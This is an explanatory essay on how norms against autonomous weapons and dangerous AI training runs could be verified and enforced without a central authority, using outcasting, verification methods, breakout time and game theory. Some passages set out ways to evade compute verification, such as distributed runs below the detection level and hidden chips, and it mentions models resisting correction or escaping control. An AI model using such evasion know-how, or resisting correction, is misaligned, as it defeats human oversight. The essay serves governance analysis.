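# Sustaining norms on military AI and dangerous training runs without a central enforcer

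## The norms in question, and what enforcement without an enforcer means

Governments and AI companies have begun to promise restraint in two areas: weapons that choose their own targets, and the training of AI models that nobody may be able to control. No court or police force can punish the most powerful parties if they break these promises. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

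A norm is a shared expectation that certain conduct is wrong, whether or not a treaty states it. A treaty rule is narrower because states must have written it into an agreement and accepted it as legally binding. Customary international law arises when states follow a general and consistent practice because they believe the law obliges them to. The Trump-Xi understanding is at most an emerging norm. Fakti's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* noted that Bessent's statement left open whether the two sides had agreed on any written mechanism. Companies cannot conclude treaties, so their promises to each other remain norms unless a government turns them into domestic law.

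A central enforcer is a body with the authority and power to punish any party that breaks a rule. A national government can be one for the companies on its territory, if it wants to act. Between states, the alternative is decentralised enforcement, in which the parties themselves, outsiders or markets punish or exclude the violator. A treaty can make the rule clearer and a breach harder to deny, but somebody still has to act on the breach.

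### Why the Security Council cannot do the job

The United Nations Security Council is the closest thing states have to a central enforcer. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can identify a threat to the peace and order measures against the state responsible. In 1992, after the Lockerbie bombing, it ordered all states to impose aviation, diplomatic and arms sanctions on Libya. The UN's founders also meant the Council to have troops at its disposal, under special agreements with member states. No state had signed such an agreement by 2011, according to Hathaway and Shapiro's *Outcasting*. Member states have instead supplied the force themselves, as in Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1991.

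The obstacle is the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) block a Chapter VII measure. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. Removing the veto would take a Charter amendment, which all five would have to ratify. The United States and China, the two states in the Shenzhen understanding, can therefore block Council enforcement against themselves and their allies.

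The Security Council can do more against weaker states, though often slowly. In 1963 it called for a voluntary arms embargo on South Africa over apartheid. Britain and France objected to punitive sanctions and abstained. The embargo became mandatory only in 1977.

### Two kinds of dangerous conduct

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person may launch it and set the area and type of target, but software then matches sensor readings to a particular target and fires. Ship-defence guns that shoot down incoming missiles have worked roughly like this for decades without much protest. People mostly object to machines that hunt human beings. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh expected civilian deaths against military gain, and critics doubt that software can make those judgements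 in unfamiliar surroundings. They also ask whom to blame when it gets them wrong, since the commander did not pick the victims and the programmer never knew of them. Some would object even to a perfectly accurate machine, because they think a human being should answer for the decision to kill. Defenders reply that software does not panic or seek revenge and might make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. UN Secretary-General António Guterres sides with the critics. In November 2026 he called such weapons politically unacceptable and said that they must be banned, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major Military Actions* (2026).

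A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. The computer adjusts the very large set of numbers that make up the model, step by step, until the model's outputs score well on examples or tasks. Developers measure a run in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and compute means the chips and chip-time used to train or run models. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years for a run of 10^26 operations, so developers spread a run of that size over tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Some people think the largest runs are dangerous because developers do not write a model's aims into it directly, and adjusting its numbers to score well leaves open what it will do in situations the training never covered. A sufficiently capable model that resisted correction could harm everyone, including the company or government that ordered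 the run. Others think this is unlikely, or expect safeguards to keep pace.

That disagreement affects enforcement. A state that builds a forbidden weapon expects to gain at an enemy's expense, but one that orders a dangerous training run gains only if it keeps control of the resulting model. A government fully convinced of the danger would therefore need little outside pressure to hold back. Proposals to halt or slow training by agreement also have to work for governments that are harder to restrain, either because they doubt the danger or because they accept it but fear a less careful rival will get there first.

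### Outcasting

Lawyers have long argued about whether rules without an enforcer count as law. The English jurist John Austin held in 1832 that law consists of a sovereign's commands backed by threats. Nations have no sovereign above them, so he concluded that the rules between them are not law in the strict sense. Oona Hathaway, an international lawyer at Yale, and her colleague Scott Shapiro, a legal philosopher, answered the modern versions of this objection. They argue that the sceptics mistake one method of enforcement, the one modern states use, for enforcement in general. They call the main alternative outcasting, which means denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership.

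Hathaway and Shapiro describe enforcement as a chain of rules. It starts with a conduct rule, such as the duty to put money in a parking meter. If a driver doesn't pay, a primary enforcement rule requires him to pay a fine. If he ignores the fine, secondary enforcement rules apply to other people, so that his employer must withhold part of his wages or the police may seize his car. In a modern state the chain ends with officials who may use force, but a chain need not end with either officials or force. Enforcement can therefore be sorted into four types, according to who acts and by what means.

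| | The regime's own officials act | Outsiders act, usually states |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical force** | Police and prisons of a modern state | Coalitions that fought in Korea and Kuwait with Security Council approval |
| **Exclusion** | The World Health Organization barring a state from its governing bodies | Trade retaliation by members of the World Trade Organization |

Most enforcement of international law falls in the bottom right cell. One can also use the chain to judge a new norm, by writing out its links and looking for the point where nobody has a duty or a motive to act.

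Medieval Iceland relied on private citizens to enforce its laws. From 930 until it submitted to Norway in 1262-64, it had a legislature and courts but no police or public prosecutors. Its one significant national officer, the Lawspeaker, recited a third of the laws from memory each year and had little or no formal power. A victim had to bring his own suit against the wrongdoer. If he won, the court could impose a three-mark fine, lesser outlawry (three years' banishment and loss of property) or full outlawry (exile for life). Anyone could kill a full outlaw without penalty. A man who failed to pay his fine became a lesser outlaw, and a lesser outlaw who stayed in the country became a full outlaw.

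Much of the system's strength came from its rules for everyone else. Anyone who sheltered an outlaw risked being outlawed too. The successful plaintiff received part of the outlaw's property, and an outlaw could earn a reprieve by killing three other outlaws. Few people could survive long in that climate without their neighbours' help, so exclusion was a serious threat.

Iceland is good evidence that courts can function for three centuries without police. It is weaker evidence that exclusion alone can enforce norms, since the plaintiff had a duty to kill a full outlaw, and some Icelanders preferred a private feud to a lawsuit. The island also had no king or feudal lords, and no defendant was as powerful relative to his neighbours as the United States or China is relative to most other states.

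The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a non-violent example of enforcement without an enforcer. In 2011 its 153 members accounted for more than 97 per cent of world trade. A member that believes another has broken the trade rules brings a complaint before a panel of experts. The WTO has no police, jails or troops, and it imposes no penalties itself. If the losing state refuses to comply, the WTO may authorise the aggrieved state to retaliate, for instance with tariffs that offset the harm.

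Adjudication matters because retaliation would itself break WTO rules without the WTO's approval. Too much retaliation could wreck the cooperation that gives members a reason to obey, and requiring a ruling first delays retaliation and limits its size. But the arrangement depends on powerful members not obstructing the adjudicator. In December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs to hear appeals, after the United States had blocked new appointments. A losing state could then stall a case by filing an appeal that nobody could decide.

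### Whom exclusion can hurt

Exclusion hurts a state only if it needs the benefits it loses. Hathaway and Shapiro give the example of Burma, which by 2011 was so isolated that other states had few benefits left to withdraw. The political scientist Gary Bass raised the opposite case, China, in a blog symposium on their article. China is deeply embedded in the world economy but so powerful that other states can hardly exclude it. Bass (2011) wrote in *Gary Bass Responds to Hathaway and Shapiro on Outcasting* that outcasting "obviously works less well against strong states than weak ones".

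Hathaway and Shapiro conceded the point, and their own evidence supports it. The more a state contributes to the common benefits, the more everyone else loses by shutting it out. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over internet gambling and obtained permission to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but had not done so by the time of their article. The sum was a small fraction of what Antigua had asked for, and the United States supplied 58.2 per cent of Antigua's imports in 2007. *Hathaway and Shapiro Respond* (2011) adds that one state that doesn't take part can undo the efforts of many. When other governments tried to isolate North Korea, Burma, Sudan and Zimbabwe, China went on doing business with them.

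Even a strong state can depend on others. Miguel Maduro, a scholar of European Union law, argued in *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting* (Opinio Juris) that exclusion gets its force from interdependence and should become more powerful as states come to need each other more. Hathaway and Shapiro agreed in their *Closing Post* (2011). That expectation now looks too simple, because a state that foresees exclusion can try to reduce its dependence. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the advanced Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence while it tried to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

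Governments can also create a benefit so that they can withdraw it from states that break the rules. Punishing a state for damaging the ozone layer by damaging it further would make no sense, so the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-depleting chemicals, restricts trade instead. Its parties may trade certain of those chemicals only with one another, and a party that breaks the limits can lose its trading rights. Hathaway and Shapiro call a penalty that withdraws something other than the benefit at issue a cross-countermeasure. Limits on dangerous training runs would need the same kind of penalty, because responding to one dangerous run with another would add to the danger.

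Exclusion works without force when those who exclude need only refuse to do something. The harder problem is that some benefits do not depend on anyone else's cooperation. Under the main convention on pollution from ships, a port state can forbid a substandard tanker to sail, but if the crew sails anyway, only force will stop it. Similarly, a supplier can refuse to sell AI chips to a violator, but no refusal by the supplier will stop the violator from using chips it already owns.

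Other critics worried more about fairness than strength. In *Outcasting as Inclusion and Exclusion* (Opinio Juris, 2011), James Gathii, who writes on international law and the developing world, asked who belongs to the excluding community and whose values it applies. He recalled that European jurists once justified colonisation by placing non-European peoples outside the community of nations. Maduro thought outcasting too uneven and unpredictable for a proper legal order. Hathaway and Shapiro replied that trade sanctions under WTO rules are quite predictable, and that the uncertainty lies in whether states are willing to use the available penalties. That is a fair defence of outcasting as a method, but it offers little reassurance when the target is a great power, because states' willingness is then most in doubt.

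### What an assessor has to ask

All of this presupposes that somebody notices the breach. Rules against discharging oil at sea long suffered because it was difficult to trace the pollution to its source. So the questions for anyone judging a norm on autonomous weapons or training runs begin with detection:

1. Is the rule precise enough, and the conduct visible enough, for others to recognise a breach?
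2. Would a breach pay, once the violator sets what it gains at first against what it may lose later?
3. Who would punish it, and why would they bear the cost when they could leave that to others?
4. What would a broken promise cost the violator in reputation?
5. Could economic sanctions after the breach hurt enough to matter?
6. Can anyone withhold chips, the machines that make them, or access to markets?
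7. Could the other parties retaliate in kind or threaten sabotage without making matters worse?
8. If a breach happens anyway, what would keep the remaining parties from abandoning the norm?

The answers for human control over weapons need not match those for limits on training, so each norm needs its own assessment.

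## Stating the rule so that a breach can be seen

Drafters of a norm must choose between a bright line and a standard. A bright line fixes in advance what counts as a breach, such as any training run above 5 × 10^26 operations. A standard names a quality and leaves someone to judge later whether the conduct had it. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons uses a well-known standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and some of the wording under discussion in Geneva resembles it. Traffic law uses both, with speed limits alongside a duty to drive with due care. The duty of due care is workable because a court settles disputed cases. Great powers have no such court over them, so each would judge its own conduct and its rivals would judge it differently.

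Outsiders can punish only what they recognise as a breach, and decentralised enforcement requires many of them to recognise the same breach. A government that imposes sanctions alone bears the economic cost and achieves little, so it wants to know that others have reached the same conclusion. With a numerical limit, governments can argue only about the facts, whereas with a standard such as "appropriate judgement" they can agree on the facts and still argue for years about whether there was a breach. If an officer approves forty targets in an hour, all proposed by software, some governments will call that appropriate judgement and others will call it rubber-stamping. Any government that would rather not act can use that disagreement as an excuse.

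Complete bans have held better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, as Lamberth and Scharre found in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. They contrast the bans on landmines and cluster munitions with the failed limits on bombing and submarine warfare. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany tried to avoid bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint ended when Hitler launched the Blitz.

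This doesn't prove that simplicity was the cause. Lamberth and Scharre also find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons of limited military value, which may be the ones states are readiest to ban outright. The United States and the Soviet Union made very complicated missile treaties work. It helped that only two countries had to agree, and that the treaties limited what they built in peacetime rather than what they used in battle.

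Bright-line rules are also easier to evade. Before the First World War the European powers outlawed poison gas, but only when it came from projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the wording technically allowed. A developer could similarly get around a limit of 5 × 10^26 operations with a run of 4.9 × 10^26, or by combining the results of two smaller runs. A standard is harder to evade this way. The ban on blinding lasers forbids lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, rather than lasers above a certain power. It has held so far, although perhaps few armies badly wanted such a weapon.

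Negotiators can also combine a numerical threshold with a standard. Crossing the threshold can trigger a duty to notify the other parties and admit inspectors, and the standard can govern what the developer must then show them. Outsiders would at least recognise a failure to notify.

### One drone, two settings

A small attack drone carries a camera, a radio, a processor and an explosive charge. In one setting, an operator watches the video, picks out a truck and orders the strike. In another, the operator marks an area on a map, and the software finds a truck and attacks it. An engineer can switch between them by changing the software, and has a strong reason to choose the second if the enemy jams the radio, because a drone that needs an operator's approval is then useless. The people under attack see an explosion either way. Even an accurate log may show only that someone pressed a button,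 not whether they had time to think.

Lamberth and Scharre consider several ways around the problem. Inspectors could examine the software, but a state could load another version after they left, and showing a weapon's code to a rival may expose the weapon's weaknesses. Devices that reported every change would reveal the switch, but they could cause a false alarm if an army installed an ordinary improvement just before a conflict. States could also build the permitted code into the hardware, where it is harder to alter.

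The alternative is to regulate what outsiders can see. Several Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missile, whatever their warheads, because a rule against nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify. The equivalent here would be a ban on all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Armies that already depend on these drones would have to give up a great deal. Rules on behaviour, such as how an armed unmanned ship may approach other vessels, would restrict armed forces less, but they can govern only conduct that other states can observe.

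*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" at the time and judged that it would still be "limited" after five years of serious effort. On whether rules on computation in data centres could be verified, its answer was "no" at the time and "yes" after the same five years of effort.

### A training limit in chips and megawatts

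Large training runs need a lot of hardware, so a limit on operations is also, indirectly, a limit on something physical. Take the limit of 5 × 10^26. Nvidia's H100, a chip that companies have used widely for training since 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second on paper in 16-bit arithmetic. In a large run it might deliver 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14. The sum is then:

- 5 × 10^26 operations ÷ 4 × 10^14 per second = 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds
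- 1.25 × 10^12 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 14.5 million chip-days
- 14.5 million chip-days ÷ 100 days = about 145,000 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that a facility with 10,000 such chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW). At that rate the run needs about 145 MW, roughly what 120,000 American homes use on average.

A newer chip reduces both the number of chips and the power needed. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the same arithmetic. At 40 per cent of that rate it delivers 9 × 10^14, and about 64,000 of them finish the run in 100 days. Nvidia rates the B200 at 1,000 watts against 700 for the H100, so scaling up the earlier ratio gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip and some 90 MW in all. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could almost halve the number of chips again, because each operation handles numbers with fewer bits.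 A limit that counts operations without specifying their bit size therefore leaves another gap.

Outsiders can find a site of this size. In the sample that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed every one below. Large sites are recognisable by their cooling plants. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. But even a clear picture of a data centre does not show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

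A violator can also spread the run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Twenty-nine such sites would supply the 145,000 H100s, and each site would draw about 5 MW, which is below the level at which the satellite search worked. The sites would have to exchange data over slower links, and nobody knows how much efficiency a determined state would lose. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the loss is minimal.

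Better algorithms weaken the limit further. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance at classifying images halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If training in general improved at that pace, then after three years a developer could get the result of a 5 × 10^26 run with a sixteenth of the compute. That would take about 9,000 H100s running for 100 days and drawing 9 MW. To keep covering the same capability, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time they did, a facility just large enough to break it would be easier to hide.

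### Methods of verification

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping a rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in two. The verifier must confirm that declared computing was what its owner said it was, and that no large undeclared computing took place in known or hidden data centres. A violator will exploit whichever part the verifier checks less thoroughly. The main methods differ in which part they cover.

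| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and satellites | Large sites, power supplies, sometimes plans | Small or disguised sites, and usually the details of the computation | Available now |
| Chip registers with inspections | Chips missing from their declared site, diversion of new chips | Older chips that nobody declared, and what the chips compute | Feasible within about a year if states grant access |
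| Security features on the chip | A chip's rough location, a record of what it ran | Anything, if the owner extracts the chip's secret key or the maker built in a back door | At least two years for secure new designs |
| Devices on the network | Traffic that does not match the declared work | Chips outside the monitored site | Months to years of development |
| Power meters | The rhythm of a training run | Undeclared sites, some disguised runs | Simulations only |
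| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of breach, including one still in planning | Projects whose staff are few, loyal or frightened | Could begin with little preparation |

Network devices must protect secrets, because no government or company will let a rival read its models and data. In the scheme of Harack and colleagues, the device produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the traffic it monitors. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it won't match if the operator later substitutes different data. The operator then submits the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected together. A program there compares the data with the code and tests it against the rule, and the other side learns only the result. A later proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), moves the recording to the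 link between the operator's data centre and the outside world. It does not cover undeclared chips or data centres.

A power meter is simpler. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw pulses. Answering users' questions does not produce this regular pulse. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control, and it detected nearly every undisguised training run. The best disguise they found often hid training from the meter for five minutes but seldom for a whole day, and in small training experiments it required roughly two to four times the compute. They had no readings from a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

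Estimates of when the devices could be ready vary. Harack and colleagues thought focused effort might produce and install off-chip devices within several months. Scher and Thiergart allowed one to two years to develop one such device, a tamper-proof enclosure with its own secure processor, and another year to fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around both on-chip and off-chip devices until researchers make substantial progress. "Several months" is best read as the shortest plausible time, since a rival state would put great skill and money into defeating the devices.

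Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check that nothing leaves. Scher and Thiergart would also limit the capacity of the data links into and out of groups of chips, so that it is enough to answer users in text but too little to join a training run spread over several sites.

Hidden chips are the weakest point. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. The example run needs about a seventh of that number. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the seabed as one possible hiding place. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than hunt for secret buildings, because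 fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced ones. A register of all new chips would stop the hidden stock from growing, but it would not find the chips that are already hidden.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties to a level that nuclear agreements have coped with. It recommends starting with an incomplete verification system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the will.

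### A ban nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids states to develop or stockpile germs and toxins for war but allows peaceful work with them. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, so states had to judge each other's purpose, and the treaty gave them no inspectors to help.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly kept a very large weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but it had no right to inspect the plant, and a complaint would have gone to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Firm evidence came only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of the programme's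 institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) see this as a failure of self-reporting without verification. It is also a reason to expect less from whistleblowers. A closed state kept tens of thousands of people quiet enough for well over a decade, and a secret training run would need far fewer people.

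Inspectors can confirm a breach that others expose, as they did in Iran. An opposition group revealed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, so that breach too came to light through people rather than routine checks. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council later imposed sanctions. Chemical weapons inspectors have a stronger power on paper, because a member state can demand an inspection of another at about 12 hours' notice and the target may not refuse. There is still no similar system for biological weapons, partly because the United States rejected a proposed one for fear of exposing companies' secrets, an objection AI companies would also raise.

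### Breakout time

Even reliable detection can come too late. Breakout time is how long a violator needs, once it starts a breach, to gain what it seeks. In that time, other parties must notice the breach, convince one another that it happened, agree on a response and give the response time to work. If this takes longer than the breakout time, they can still punish the violator but cannot stop it, and a violator that expects late detection has more reason to attempt a breach.

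The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed this reasoning. Its limits on uranium and centrifuges were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, so that other governments would have time to react. The United States withdrew in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, so the deal's collapse is weak evidence against the method.

For a training run, breakout time is the number of operations still needed divided by the number that the violator's chips deliver each day. With 145,000 H100s and a target of 5 × 10^26 operations, that is 100 days. If discovery takes 30 days, agreement another 60 and the response 30 more, the run ends 20 days before the response takes effect, which gives the violator time to copy the finished model to secret locations. Twice as many chips would cut the breakout time to 50 days.

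A lawful head start further shortens the time a breach takes. A developer that stops at a permitted 4 × 10^26 operations and saves the model needs only another 10^26, which the same chips can finish in 20 days. The parties should therefore set the limit well below the level they fear, and they may also have to restrict how many chips anyone can connect. They need a generous margin because capable models already help researchers build their successors, so later progress may be faster than earlier progress.

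The drone's breakout time may be no longer than a software update takes, which is too short for any inspection schedule. A rule on autonomous weapons must therefore either restrict hardware that takes months to change or rely on consequences for the violator afterwards.

### Signs of a badly stated rule

If every party claims that it already complies, the wording may be too loose to forbid anything. The Trump-Xi understanding may have this problem, since neither government has named a weapon or practice that it would have to give up. Universal compliance doesn't prove that a rule is too loose. States agreed in advance to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed and military bases off the moon, and those rules describe acts that everyone would recognise. A useful test is to ask the parties separately, before they sign, for an example of a breach by their own side, and then compare the answers.

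It is also a bad sign if a finding of breach depends on the accused party's own account of its intentions, or on records that only it holds. Another is that a tired pilot or a careless engineer could break the rule by accident, because the other side may retaliate before anyone has established that it was a mistake. Numerical limits can be vague too. A limit of 5 × 10^26 operations is of little use until the parties agree on the size of an operation, whether later fine-tuning counts towards the total, and when two runs count as one.

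## Working out whether a breach pays

Suppose two governments have each promised not to field a certain weapon. Each would gain most by fielding it while the other held back, but both would rather hold back together than field it together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Give the four outcomes the following yearly payoffs, which are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a breach is worth to a government:

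| Outcome for one government | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaches alone | T | 5 |
| Both keep the promise | R | 3 |
| Both breach | P | 1 |
| It keeps the promise while the other breaches | S | 0 |

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) defines the game by the ordering T > R > P > S. He adds the usual condition that R exceeds the average of S and T, so that the parties cannot do better by taking turns to breach. Here R is 3 and the average is 2.5.

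If the governments choose only once, each does better by breaching, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaches. Both therefore breach and get 1, although they would each have got 3 by complying. Mutual breach is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome where neither party can gain by changing only its own choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains.

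Governments usually deal with each other for years, though. *The emergence of cooperation among egoists* (Axelrod, 1981) uses a repeated version of the game to study when selfish parties would cooperate without a central authority. Whether they do depends on how much they care about later rounds, which the discount factor, δ, measures on a scale from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 today.

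The simplest threat is to keep the promise until the other side breaches and then never cooperate again. Under that threat a government compares two sums:

- Restraint for good: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)
- A breach now and mutual breach ever after: T + δP/(1 − δ)

Restraint pays at least as well when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives:

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

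With the payoffs above, the required δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so a government that values next year's payoff at half of this year's or more does better to keep its promise. The required δ depends heavily on the payoff from a lone breach. If a permitted weapon did nearly the same job as the banned one, cutting that payoff from 5 to 3.5, the required δ would fall to 0.2.

Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but not certain. If each government expects the other to breach every year, each does best to breach too, however patient both are. The threat to end cooperation for good also has to be believable, and a government that carried it out would itself lose 2 a year. Real governments need milder responses, partly because some accusations will be mistaken.

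δ depends on how likely the relationship is to continue, as well as on patience. A government may value next year at 0.95 of this year but see only an 80 per cent chance that the relationship will continue in its present form. It should then use 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Leaders who expect AI to upend world politics within a few years therefore have a low δ even if they are patient. A known final year would be worse still. Nobody could punish a breach in that year, so both sides would breach. They would then have nothing to lose by breaching the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Axelrod's players avoid this because they don't know when the game will end.

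### A breach that stays hidden

The condition above assumes that the other government finds out within a year. If the breach stays hidden for k years, the violator collects T in each of them before cooperation ends, and the condition becomes:

**δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

With the same illustrative payoffs, the lowest δ that sustains the norm rises quickly:

| Years before discovery | Lowest δ that makes restraint pay |
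|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 14 | 0.95 |

Firm evidence of the Soviet germ-weapons programme took roughly fourteen years to emerge after the ban took effect. A government with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 would keep its promise if it expected a breach to be discovered after six years, but would break it if it expected discovery after seven. Better detection can therefore keep a government to its promise, as greater patience can, and is much easier to negotiate.

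### A breach that wins

Late punishment still requires someone able to carry it out, and in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) doubt that this will always be the case with advanced AI. Reciprocity works because the players meet again, but one breach might make the violator so powerful that nobody could retaliate afterwards. They compare this with being the first to have nuclear weapons.

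To put this into the sum, let w be the probability that a breach wins a decisive advantage. The winner receives a prize worth V today, on top of the first year's 5, and nobody can punish it. If the breach fails, cooperation ends as before. Take δ = 0.9 and V = 100, again as illustrations:

- Restraint for good pays 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30.
- A failed breach pays 5 now and 1 a year afterwards, or 5 + 9 = 14.
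- A successful breach pays 5 + 100 = 105.
- On average a breach pays 14(1 − w) + 105w = 14 + 91w.

The two choices have equal value when w = 16/91, or about 18 per cent. Above that, the norm fails, even though δ is far above the 0.5 that was enough before.

Harsher penalties have a limited effect because they fall only on a violator whose attempt fails. If sanctions cut the failed violator's income from 1 a year to nothing, a breach pays 5 + 100w, and the tipping point rises only to 25 per cent. Threats about later years have no effect on a violator that is sure to win.

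Greater patience doesn't solve the problem either. A prize worth 100 at δ = 0.9 could be a lasting income of about 11.1 a year. If δ rises to 0.99, that income is worth about 1,100, while restraint is worth 300. The tipping point moves only from 18 to 20 per cent, because a more patient government places a higher value on both permanent dominance and permanent cooperation.

This is the main reason to doubt threats of later punishment in the case of advanced AI. Its strength depends on w, and people disagree widely about w. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager noted in 2024 that rivals could often replicate an AI achievement within months, which suggests a low w. But they thought the gap might widen if AI systems began to produce insights that built on one another. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to put itself beyond challenge. That is some evidence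 that a large lead need not be decisive, although another government might have used the same lead differently.

Leaders decide using their own estimate of w, and they can be badly wrong about a technological lead. President Harry Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would never build an atomic bomb, although Robert Oppenheimer argued that it soon would.

Other parties can reduce w if they can stop a breach before it succeeds. In the earlier breakout example, the response came 20 days too late. A response three weeks sooner would have stopped the violator from finishing the model, which is worth more than a severe penalty a year later.

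### Why ordinary weapons are easier

An army that switches its drones to autonomous attack may win a battle, but its rival can usually copy the change, and both sides will still exist next year. So w is close to zero, and the simple condition is a fair guide. The advantage from some weapons also shrinks as a state acquires more of them. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, one more warhead was worth little, and Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager think this helped the two sides agree to limit their numbers. A state that expects to lose a war is an exception, because it may have almost no future to protect, and then even a modest advantage can make a breach worthwhile.

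The historical record is less encouraging than the arithmetic. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager list arms control treaties back to 1868 and find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. British analysts, for example, thought germ weapons would add negligible deterrence to that of nuclear bombs. The 1972 treaty limiting ballistic missile defences covered a technology that would not have changed the strategic balance at the time, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look workable.

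These cases fit the formula, since the temptation T − R was small while the rules held. But we can learn little about punishment from the record, because a state that keeps a promise it has no reason to break has not been deterred.

### When the violator shares the catastrophe

In the analysis so far, the winner keeps control of what it builds. People who think advanced AI could escape its makers' control object that this leaves out the most important outcome. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt) rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

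In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, while either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag, but a hunter who thinks the other will leave does better to go after a hare. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both stay and one in which both leave. A party in such a game breaches only because it fears that the other will. This is an assurance problem, so proof that the others are keeping the rule can do more to prevent a breach than a threat of punishment.

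A single example can produce either game. Suppose that two governments can each race to build a very powerful AI or hold back, with the following illustrative payoffs. If both hold back, each gets 30. If one races alone and keeps control of the AI, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both race and the winner keeps control, each can expect 20 after the costs of the race. If a lone racer or the winner of a race loses control, everyone gets −100. Let c be the probability of losing control if one or both governments race.

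| Outcome for one government | It believes c = 10% | It believes c = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 30 | 30 |
| It races alone | 80 | 0 |
| Both race | 8 | −40 |
| It holds back while the other races | −10 | −50 |

At 10 per cent this is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the other government does. By 50 per cent it has become a stag hunt, in which racing is better only if the other government races too. The change happens at 35 per cent, where racing alone is worth 30, the same as mutual restraint.

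That figure depends heavily on how bad the government thinks a catastrophe would be. If it counts losing control as −1,000 instead of −100, the switch comes at about 6 per cent. Two leaders can therefore agree on the probability of catastrophe and still be playing different games, because one cares more about what it would destroy.

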